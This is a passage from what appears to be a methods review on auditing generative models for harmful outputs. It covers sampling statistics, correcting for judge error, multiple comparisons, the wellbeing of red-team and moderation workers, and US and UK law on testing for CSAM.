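An auditor can't get those 300 tries by running 30 prompts ten times each. Outputs from the same prompt tend to be alike, so a tenth output adds less information than the first output from a new prompt. In the extreme case where each prompt always gives the same result, the auditor effectively has only 30 tries and an upper bound of about 10%.

Running the same prompt again usually adds some information, but less than an independent try would. Miller works through an example in which prompts' success rates range evenly from 0% to 100%. By that arithmetic, 30 prompts run ten times each are worth about 75 independent tries. The usual remedy is to calculate the standard error from each prompt's average, or to use a "clustered" formula that allows for similar items. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, using this formula tripled the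 standard error.

The 14,250 queries in *AnimalFarm* came from only 65 source scenes, which the researchers varied by character, language and task and ran three times on each model. The margin of error on the 88.3% rate would be about 0.5 percentage points if all the queries were independent, and about 8 points if every query from a scene gave the same result. The true margin is somewhere in between. Chu and colleagues present their rates only as descriptions of this test.

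Repeating a prompt is still useful for finding rare failures. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found a failure rate of about 6.8% at a moderate temperature (the setting for how random a text model's choices are) and 7.6% at a higher one. At a failure rate of 6.8%, three independent answers contain no failure about 81% of the time.

The effect of extra tries on the rate depends on how failures are spread across prompts. The earlier example, in which a 2% failure rate became 64% after 50 tries, assumed that every prompt was equally likely to fail. If a model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, its rate stays at 2% however many tries the auditor makes. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread when they tested two Llama 2 chat models on 100 prompts. With one try, the success rate stayed near 20%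 at all but the highest temperatures. With 49 tries, the share of prompts that succeeded at least once rose with temperature, because many prompts that almost never worked at lower temperatures worked occasionally at higher ones.

Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four text models and collected 20 answers per prompt at various temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer, and 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model, got answers with different labels. For one model, a single answer matched the verdict from all 20 about 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends ten answers per prompt when an audit combines temperatures. Ten answers are enough to find a model's usual behaviour, but about 60% of the time they would miss a failure that happens once in 20 tries.

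More tries also give the labeller more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and its mistakes are independent, about 40% of prompts that produce only harmless outputs will have at least one flag after 50 tries. An auditor who counts a prompt as harmful after any flag therefore needs to know the labeller's error rate for the whole set of tries as well as for single outputs.

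### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

A labeller's flags include the harmful outputs it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags. Its specificity is one minus its false positive rate, so

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity}\times\text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true rate})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

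The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a model's outputs. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 93 are harmful, and the labeller catches about 75 of them. It also flags about 45 of the 907 harmless ones, which makes 120 flags. With this labeller, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above.

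Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, usually from a sample that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the interval. If $r$ is the observed rate, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

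$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of outputs tested, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled harmless and harmful outputs used to measure the labeller's accuracy. With 1,000 outputs and 100 human labels of each kind, the 9.3% estimate has an interval of roughly 3% to 15%. About three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, because most outputs are harmless and a small error in the false positive rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the human labels between harmless and harmful outputs to narrow the interval. In this example, their rule would assign nearly four times as many to harmless outputs.

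The correction can also give impossible answers. If the same labeller flagged only 3% of outputs, fewer than expected from its false positives alone on a completely harmless model, the corrected rate would be −2.7%. Three of the four corrected rates in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of invented product recommendations, fell below zero because the specificity estimate relied on just three human labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, an automatic check flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, so no formula could have recovered the true rate from its results.

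### When the labeller treats models differently

An auditor with many variants to test has the most to gain from the correction if a single measurement of the labeller's accuracy can serve for all of them. This requires the labeller to catch the same share of unsafe outputs, and wrongly flag the same share of safe ones, on every variant. Equal overall accuracy isn't enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are each unsafe half the time, and the labeller judges about 80% of the outputs from each correctly. It rates 46% of the first system's outputs unsafe and 60% of the second's. Those figures imply that it catches 76% of unsafe outputs from the first and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

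Applying the same correction to every variant can widen such a gap. Suppose a variant has a true harm rate of 9.3%, and the labeller's specificity is 0.90 on its style of picture instead of the usual 0.95. The labeller will flag 16.5% of the outputs, and the usual correction will give an estimate of 15.4%. The variant will look 6 points more harmful than an equally harmful one with ordinary pictures, although their raw flag rates differ by only 4.5 points. The correction divides any such error by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so a weaker labeller magnifies it more.

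*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data, in which a judge marked two text models' answers to biology questions. The first model was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points, so even the interval's limits had the wrong model ahead. There was a warning sign, because the judge was barely better than guessing on the first model's answers and clearly better on the second's. There was no such warning on maths questions, where the judge's accuracy did not differ clearly between the models. The two models were almost tied on those questions, but the shared correction still put the first one 8.9 points behind.

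One repair is to have people label a small random sample of each model's outputs. Prediction-powered inference combines those labels with the automatic ones:

$$\hat\theta = \bar h + \lambda\,(\hat r_{\text{all}} - \hat r_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the harm rate that people found in the sample, and $\hat r_{\text{all}}$ and $\hat r_{\text{sample}}$ are the automatic labeller's rates for all the outputs and for the sample. The simplest version sets $\lambda$ to 1. Suppose the labeller flags 16.5% of a variant's 1,000 outputs. In a random sample of 200, it flags 17% and people find 10% harmful. The estimate is 10% + (16.5% − 17%) = 9.5%. The labeller's extra false alarms on this variant appear in both automatic rates and largely cancel out. More refined versions choose $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the automatic labels are nearly useless, they set $\lambda$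 close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

For the biology questions, this method correctly put the first model ahead, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true gap of 4.8. Fiedler therefore advises doubting every estimate when the judge is that poor, and asks researchers to report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model. The method also saves less human work than its name suggests. For the variant above, the interval would be only about an eighth shorter than one from the 200 human labels alone.

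The sample also has to be random, or the auditor has to weight it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) had people check 100 answers that a judge had labelled safe and 100 that it had labelled unsafe. They disagreed with 14 labels, and in 13 of those cases the judge had called a harmful answer safe. The researchers conclude that their harm rates are slightly too low. But 13% of the "safe" answers were harmful, and most models give far more safe answers than unsafe ones. If the same error rates held for a model with a measured harm rate of 10%, its true rate would be about 22%.

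### Comparing many variants

A platform usually wants to know whether a variant is more harmful than its base model. Running the same prompts on both makes the comparison more precise because some prompts are more likely than others to produce harmful outputs with any model. Suppose that 50 of 500 prompts produce harm with the base model and 70 do with the variant, a difference of 4 points. If the auditor ignores the pairing, the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 8 points. Suppose also that 40 prompts produce harm with both models, 30 only with the variant and 10 only with the base. The paired interval then runs from 1.5 to 6.5 points, so the variant is probably more harmful.

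Averaging several outputs per prompt, in addition to pairing, makes smaller differences between models detectable. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers a test with 164 coding problems. Without pairing, two models have to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these comparisons, notes that a text model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

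Testing thousands of variants also produces many false alarms. If a test wrongly flags a variant as worse than its base 5% of the time, 10,000 variants that are no worse will produce about 500 false alarms. The count can easily be higher if standard errors are underestimated. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports another researcher's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of text models are 40% to 60% too small. If they were half their proper size, the false alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 21%, and the 10,000 variants would produce about 2,100 false alarms.

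The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 10,000 variants, a difference then has to exceed about 4.4 standard errors instead of 1.6, so the auditor will miss many variants that really are worse. A milder remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, aims to limit the share of flagged variants that are false alarms, to 10% for example. With either remedy, the auditor should test the flagged variants again with new prompts. The highest rates in the first test are probably due partly to chance, so they will tend to fall in the second.

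### Rates that follow a known cause

An auditor rarely knows a model's true harm rate, so it is hard to check whether these estimates respond to real differences. For *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) created such differences by training image models with the same design and settings on collections that differed in their share of unsafe images. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to produce harmful ones, and four automatic evaluators scored the results. The main evaluator gave these rates for the models trained on about 8 million images.

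| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The measured rate of unsafe images rose with the share of unsafe training images, and all four evaluators ranked the models in the same order. But their estimates differed, ranging from 9.2% to 19.3% for the model trained on no unsafe images. This is good evidence for comparing models using one evaluator rather than comparing rates from different ones. The choice of prompts mattered even more. On ordinary prompts, every model produced unsafe images only about 1% of the time, so an audit that used only those prompts would have missed the effect.

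The result also survives a check for chance. The researchers trained five copies each of the 0% and 1.2% models from different random starting points, and tested every copy five times. They report average rates of 17.7% and 21.8%, with intervals that don't overlap. Those intervals treat the 25 tests of each kind of model as independent, although they come from only five trained copies. Using one average per copy widens the interval for the 0% model from 16.7–18.8% to about 15–20%, which is still below the other model's. (The published table of these tests has an identical first row and first column for each model, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures may be slightly off.)

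A model's harm rate doesn't reliably show how the model came to be harmful. Nearly doubling the share of unsafe training images, from 5% to 9.6%, raised the harm rate by less than a percentage point. A model trained on 100,000 images, 1.2% of them unsafe, had a harm rate of 23.5%, higher than the model trained on 8 million images with the same unsafe share. Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned all their models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that no evaluator considered unsafe. Every model's harm rate rose, by 4.0 to 9.6 points. The model that had never trained on an unsafe image went from 16.6% to 25.3%, almost the same rate as the model trained on 5% unsafe images had before fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic. A platform therefore can't conclude that an uploader trained a variant on harmful pictures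 just because the variant has a higher harm rate than its base model.

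## What the work does to reviewers

Even a heavily automated audit needs people to look at some outputs, to measure a labeller's error rate, settle disputed cases or confirm what a search has found. Most research on how harmful material affects the people who review it concerns content moderators, who check what users post on social media and other sites. Much less research covers red-teamers, whose work differs from moderation in ways that could make it easier or harder to bear.

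### Who sees the material, and for how long

Working conditions differ greatly among red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes red-teaming by company staff, contract workers at outside vendors (often overseas), crowdworkers and volunteers. Staff have the most job security but may not be free to refuse an assignment. Contract workers tend to have fewer legal protections, and non-disclosure agreements can stop people from discussing their working conditions. More than 2,000 volunteers tested language models at one hacking conference in 2023. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the protection that organisers choose to provide.

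The most detailed study of professionals is by Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*. Between June and August 2023, they surveyed 67 people employed to moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming.

| | All 67 respondents | The 9 red-teamers |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours spent with content | 30–40 hours for 61% of people | Median of 15 hours |
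| Continuous hours per day | Median of 3.5 | Median of 1.5 |
| Exposed to hate speech | 78% | 8 of 9 |
| Exposed to self-harm content | 78% | 8 of 9 |
| Used professional support, such as therapy | 72% | 5 of 9 |

The red-teamers spent much less time with harmful content than the group as a whole, probably because red-teaming was rarely a full-time job in 2023. Several expected their workload to grow. Four of the nine also moderated content and labelled data, so it is hard to say which job caused any symptoms they had.

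### Imagining the harm and causing it

Unlike moderators, who judge what other people have made, red-teamers have to think of the harm, write the prompt and then look at the result. According to Gillespie and colleagues, this can mean adopting the persona of a harasser, sex trafficker or terrorist and working out how that person would misuse the system. One of the red-teamers in *AURA* read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there use language, then shared this with the team.

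Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves for doing it. They describe this as a form of moral injury, which is distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Moderators don't have a similar reason to feel guilty about getting better at their job.

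This finding comes from interviews, and the researchers did not measure how common the feeling was or how long it lasted. They later presented eleven challenges of content work to 14 people in workshops, and moral injury from harmful content was among the three that drew the least agreement. Only one of the 14 described their role as testing AI, so the result is weak evidence about red-teamers. It does suggest that not everyone who works with such content experiences moral injury.

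In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) treat harm to red-teamers as a workplace safety issue. They call red-teaming "interactional labour" because the tester helps create the distressing content instead of only observing it. They argue that taking part is worse than watching, citing research on US veterans. Those who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen.

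It is plausible that causing simulated harm is stressful, even for red-teamers who know they are harming nobody. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. The reaction was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with the learner only through text. However, stress during a laboratory session is very different from lasting injury, and unlike the participants, the veterans had killed real people.

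The paper contains no new data on red-teamers, and its direct evidence comes mainly from *AURA* and press accounts. It also shares an author with both *AURA* and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, so the three shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another.

The paper's practical suggestions come from other professions:

- **Actors** use "de-roling" to separate themselves from a character after a performance, and discuss with colleagues how playing it felt. Red-teamers could use a separate computer profile or chat application for their adversarial persona.
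- **Therapists and social workers** benefit from a varied caseload, so managers could assign red-teamers to different kinds of project.
- **Conflict photographers** treat distressing images like radiation, where the dose matters. They learn their own early signs of trouble, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and cut their exposure when those signs appear.
- **Content moderators** shrink pictures, turn off the sound and talk to colleagues after seeing something especially bad.

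These are sensible and mostly cheap ideas, but Pendse and colleagues did not test them on red-teamers.

### An audit whose reviewers enjoyed it

The Anthropic audit appears to contradict this picture. Ganguli and colleagues report that people enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions. In their survey, which used a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), the average scores were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 for both ashamed and afraid, and 1.73 for attentive, the highest. Some participants commented on how much fun the tasks were.

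However, the survey covered people reviewing transcripts, not the 324 people who attacked the models. It drew 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The researchers say the attackers enjoyed their work too, citing surveys and informal feedback, but the only wellbeing survey they describe is the one about reviewing, which can't show whether writing successful attacks made people feel ashamed.

The averages could also hide a few bad experiences. An average of 0.31 across 49 responses could mean that many people were slightly upset, or that about five responses reported strong upset and the rest none. The researchers sent the survey through a chat channel they shared with the reviewers, and responses were sporadic. Reviewers who disliked the work may have been less likely to answer.

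Working conditions probably explain much of the remaining difference from *AURA*. The Anthropic reviewers read only text, earned an hourly rate, could preview a transcript and skip it, and could talk to the researchers and one another every day. The attackers could choose their own topics and stop at any time. Most respondents in *AURA* were full-time employees, and many felt pressure from targets for hours worked or items reviewed.

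Trust and safety professionals advised Anthropic's researchers to pay people for their time, because quotas add stress. The researchers followed this advice for reviewing, but paid most of the attackers for each set of five conversations. Another protection, letting testers choose their topics, can weaken the audit because they may avoid the subjects that most need testing.

### What surveys of moderators have measured

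Researchers have surveyed hundreds of moderators using standard psychological questionnaires. For *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. On a ten-question measure of distress over the past week, 24.4% scored in the moderate-to-severe range. About a third (33.8%) had scores associated with clinical depression, and 28.8% scored low on a separate wellbeing scale.

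Spence's earlier surveys found more distress, with 34.6% of moderators in the moderate-to-severe range. People in distress may have been more likely to take part, because those surveys were open to anyone online. Longer exposure might also explain some of the gap, since the earlier respondents had been in the job for an average of 52 months, compared with 21 in the new study. Pendse and colleagues give a far higher figure of 93.1% for a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and others. That figure is hard to reconcile with Spence and DeMarco's own summary, so it may be an error or include milder distress.

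Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored 4.7 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less than monthly, and 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Daily exposure may have caused these differences, but the survey asked about content that moderators personally found distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more of it distressing.

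The survey had no comparison group of people doing similar work without the harmful content. The closest it came was asking the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support about their wellbeing, and half said it had improved since the move. The content could still be harmful, because better pay or fewer angry customers could outweigh its effect, but the answers do show that a moderator's distress can't automatically be blamed on the content. But a survey of current staff misses people who left because they couldn't cope.

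Rates of traumatic stress in related jobs give a rough idea of the risk to reviewers. *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material* (Woodhams and Duran, 2024) cites a study in which 25% of US investigators of internet crimes against children reported high secondary traumatic stress, and another in which 13% of Canadian lawyers had PTSD over an eight-month period. Both jobs can involve meeting victims or offenders. Forensic scientists who went to crime scenes reported more secondary stress than those who stayed in the laboratory, so people who only see images might be less affected.

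Individual cases show that the harm can be severe. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD. Spence and DeMarco mention a Spanish court ruling that a moderator's mental health condition was work-related, and Meta's settlement of a case accusing it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury. We can't tell from these cases how common such injuries are, and a settlement doesn't establish that the company was at fault.

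The rates for moderators could overstate the risk to red-teamers, because red-teamers in *AURA* spent fewer hours with the content and the pictures in an audit are usually synthetic. The rates could also understate it, because moderators' questionnaires can't measure the guilt of having caused an output. The evidence on red-teamers so far consists mostly of a few interviews, nine survey responses and personal accounts, which is too little to estimate their risk reliably.

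### Warnings, time limits and rotation

Warnings let people decline work they know would affect them badly. Several participants in *AURA* said they had not received adequate warning, and one workshop participant called their own team's job advertisement "absurdly vague". Ganguli and colleagues used both warnings and opt-outs, but had no comparison group without them. Even when workers can opt out, an employee worried about a performance review may keep going, as may a crowdworker paid only for finished tasks.

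The evidence for time limits is correlational. In *AURA*, people who spent more continuous hours a day with content tended to sleep worse, with a correlation of 0.43. For total weekly exposure, the correlation was 0.36. This is weak support for frequent breaks, since continuous hours account for only about 18% of the variation in sleep quality and other features of the job could affect both. Spence and DeMarco's results suggest that avoiding daily exposure in particular may help, because moderators who saw distressing content weekly or monthly fared about as well as those who saw it less often.

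Rotation could achieve that by moving people to harmless material on most days. The same amount of harmful content would then reach more people, which is an improvement only if occasional exposure does much less damage than daily exposure. Neither study tested rotation or time limits directly. Quotas also make both harder to use. One workshop participant said even a useful career event would be hard to attend because it would take time from assigned production hours.

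Auditors have another reason to limit reviewers' exposure to harmful content. A moderator in *AURA* described becoming hardened to it and said that this could cloud their judgement. If reviewers gradually stop noticing milder harm, the measured harm rate will fall even if the model hasn't changed. Auditors could check for this by putting some outputs from earlier weeks back into the queue and comparing the new labels with the old.

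### Blurred and greyscale pictures

Changing how pictures look is one of the few protections that researchers have tested in experiments. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to see the same 32 pictures, most of them disturbing, in their original form, in greyscale or with a blur. Participants decided whether each picture broke a set of rules based on Facebook's, then read neutral articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever a picture came back to mind.

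Neither greyscale nor blur helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the number of intrusive memories did not differ significantly. Participants who saw blurred pictures said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't protect them.

In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to see the pictures, and 70% chose the originals, often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose greyscale or blur did no better on mood or anxiety, and found their intrusive memories more distressing, though they may have been more sensitive to begin with. Most of them still believed the changes had made the pictures less upsetting. This is a reason to be cautious about user ratings, including *AURA*'s finding that people who spent longer continuous periods with content rated blurring as more useful.

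Lewitzka and colleagues describe earlier studies with more encouraging results. When 76 real moderators switched to greyscale pictures for two weeks, their positive feelings increased, but their negative feelings did not change. Blurring lowered the positive feelings of 37 others, who found it frustrating. All these moderators had seen unmodified pictures first, so they could guess the purpose of the change. In another experiment, people who could adjust the blur with a slider felt better afterwards than people who saw unblurred pictures, so control over each picture may matter more than the blur itself.

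The new experiments lasted about half an hour, used still pictures and included few people with moderation experience. They are good evidence that a fixed filter brings little immediate relief, but they can't rule out a benefit over months of work. They also don't show whether filters make reviewers less accurate. Scores were almost identical in all groups, but the researchers counted only the 14 most obvious violations and excluded anyone who got more than three of those wrong.

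### Prepared prompts

Testers who are given a list of prompts don't have to invent harmful ones themselves. Two of the red-teamers in *AURA* worked this way, and one found it reassuring to be able to think, "I didn't come up with this." This protection is attractive because it addresses the guilt that seems particular to red-teaming, and because many audits already use fixed prompt sets for other reasons.

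The evidence comes from only a couple of interviews, though, and the tester still has to look at the outputs. Somebody also has to write or check the list of prompts. Software can do most of the writing, but people still had to check the prompts for *FVH-Bench*. Using prepared prompts also loses some of what human testers do best, such as noticing an odd result and following it up.

### Counselling and training

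Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but more than a quarter had not used it. One interviewee said that wellbeing sessions were not available to vendors' staff, and another found therapy a waste of time because they couldn't discuss problems from outside work. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which moderators avoided counselling because they didn't want to traumatise the counsellor or feared that their employer would find out. Gillespie and colleagues point out that organisers of red-teaming events can't treat unused therapists as proof that nobody needed help.

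The evidence that counselling works is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but showed no significant difference in general distress or wellbeing. People who are struggling have more reason to seek help, so this kind of comparison can make a useful service look ineffective. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Those who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, which is a reason to keep counsellors clearly separate from management. An earlier study by Spence and others, cited by Pendse and colleagues, found less distress among moderators who talked to colleagues, so a shared chat channel like the one at Anthropic might help as much as formal counselling.

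Another option is to train people before they are in trouble. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who had regular paid sessions on skills such as calming themselves. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average secondary traumatic stress went from 21.1 in the first three months of the job to 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly.

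The researchers, who all work for TaskUs, suggest that the training protected people. They had no untrained control group because they considered it unethical to withhold support, so they can't know whether secondary stress would have risen without the training. The company also screens applicants for psychological traits, and only 131 of the 311 moderators had results at the last stage. The others may have left, declined the survey or started too late to reach that stage.

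The stress results are less reassuring than the researchers' summary suggests. Average perceived stress was 12.0, in the scale's low range, among the new moderators who answered the stress questions, and 15.1, in the moderate range, among those who had been there for about a year. The researchers did not compare the two groups because they were different people, but a standard comparison of separate groups gives a difference of roughly 1 to 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Some of the difference could also be because the groups joined at different times.

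Comparing different kinds or amounts of training would avoid leaving anyone without support. Such tests are worth doing because well-meant measures can backfire. In one study that Savio and colleagues cite, moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures during their breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

### What automation leaves to people

Automation could protect reviewers by screening pictures they would rather not see, and some of the workers in *AURA* welcomed it for that reason. But Pendse and colleagues warn that automated red-teaming may leave people with material that is poorly represented in its training data, which could be more disturbing than what they see now. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will hide the remaining human work and spend less on protecting the people who do it. Both are predictions, but a simple calculation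 shows how the first could come true.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are harmful. Without automation, reviewers look at all 10,000. If a classifier checks the outputs first, catching 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers look at only 875 outputs, of which 400 are harmful and 475 are harmless. Their workload falls by 91%, but the number of harmful outputs they see falls by only 20%. Nearly half of what they review is now harmful, compared with one in twenty before.

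Whether reviewers are better off depends on how the saved time is used. If they spend it on other work, they see less harm and finish sooner. If the company instead audits eleven times as many models with the same staff, they again review about 9,600 outputs, but around 4,400 of those are harmful. Social media moderation gives some reason to expect the worse outcome. Lewitzka and colleagues say that software can remove most content that breaks the rules, yet a human moderator still assesses about 700 to 2,000 of the more difficult items a day.

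Reviewers see the software's false alarms as well as the worst material. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, most of the answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful turned out to be harmless. People who label a random sample to measure a classifier's error rate will also see mostly harmless outputs if the model rarely produces harm.

An auditor can decide which outputs reviewers see. Gore and explicit sexual content are often upsetting but easy to classify, so reviewers may need to check a reliable tool's flags only occasionally. In tests by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, few of the flags OpenAI's tool raised in those categories were wrong. An auditor might accept some false alarms to spare reviewers from confirming every flag.

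That would leave reviewers with the unclear cases, many of which involve hate, stereotypes or local customs. These are often less graphic, but they can be hard on the people best qualified to judge them. An audit that asks members of a targeted group to label hateful pictures, as *STAR* recommends for text, repeatedly exposes them to attacks on people like themselves. A red-teamer in *AURA* wanted diverse teams for this work, but warned that repeatedly seeing insults about one's own identity could have a long-term effect.

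To check whether automating part of an audit has helped reviewers, an organisation could record how many harmful outputs each person sees per hour, and how severe they are, before and after the change. Many of the workers in *AURA* already felt pressure from measures of hours or volume, and they were more receptive to measures that also included severity.

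## When the law forbids producing the test output

An auditor can test whether a model produces gore by asking for it and looking at the output. Running the same test for CSAM is a crime in many countries, even if the auditor only wants to make the model safer. Without outputs to label, the auditor can't estimate a harm rate. A company that can't lawfully hold the images also can't train a classifier on them or measure how many the classifier misses. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that most organisations have no access to CSAM and that no public benchmark exists for tools that detect CSAM prompts and outputs.

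### Figures on AI-generated material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity whose analysts find and assess child sexual abuse imagery online, publishes the most detailed counts. It reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026). Videos account for the increase. The IWF found 3,440 in 2025, up from 13 in 2024 (*AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels*, 2026).

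The number of still images found by the IWF has since risen sharply, from 4,512 in all of 2025 to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, as Pandey (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. But if the IWF counted the same way throughout, its figures imply that the number had fallen by about a third in 2025, from about 7,000 in 2024.

These counts also depend on where analysts look. A single dark-web forum yielded 3,512 AI-generated images in one month, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a statement by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The counts are therefore a minimum for the amount of material in circulation and a rough guide to the trend.

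In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These figures count reports, so they can't be compared directly with the IWF's image counts. Part of the increase may come from companies getting better at noticing AI-generated material.

Another IWF finding matters more to people who audit adapted models. The IWF found an anonymous web page with links to models that imitate 128 named victims of child sexual abuse, according to a UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

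### United States law

Section 2256 of title 18 of the US Code defines CSAM as pictures of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18, including computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real minor and pictures altered to show an identifiable one. Section 2252A bans distributing, receiving and possessing such material. Section 1466A bans producing or possessing obscene depictions of minors, including drawings, whether or not the child exists. Both sections punish attempts, so an auditor could break the law even if the model refused every request.

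Neither section exempts safety research. The closest thing to an exemption is a defence for someone who has fewer than three of the pictures and promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement. This defence covers possession but not production, and an audit with thousands of prompts could produce three or more pictures within minutes.

Kale and colleagues say that prompting a model for CSAM violates US law. The law is less clear on pictures of entirely fictional children. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on virtual images, and *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal status of some AI-generated material as debated. An auditor can't safely rely on this ambiguity, because they can't know in advance whether a picture will resemble a real child or whether a court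 would find it obscene.

### United Kingdom law

Making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is illegal in the UK, however it is made. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government accepts that the law prevents companies from testing their models or exposes them to significant legal risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a new offence for specialised models and a route to lawful testing, but the two are at different stages.

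| Part of the law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law on abuse images | Bans making, possessing and distributing the pictures, including AI-generated ones | In force |
| Sections 72–74 of the 2026 Act | Ban making, possessing and supplying a "CSA image-generator" | Not in force on 25 August 2026 |
| Sections 111–112 of the 2026 Act | Let ministers create a defence for authorised testers | In force since 29 June 2026 |

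The new offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "thing" for creating abuse images. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include a LoRA adapter. The maximum sentence is five years. According to the UK government's factsheet, the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not developers whose models other people misuse.

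An October news report, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), says the government has already made it illegal to adapt or distribute such models. But under the Act's commencement rules, the offence takes effect only on the dates that ministers in London and Edinburgh and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice set for their parts of the UK.

The offence will also affect non-generative audits once it is in force, because having a specialised adapter can be a crime. The Act provides a defence for people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others for intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. An outside researcher might be able to use the crime-prevention defence but would have to prove it in court. That defence also covers only the model, not any pictures the researcher makes with it.

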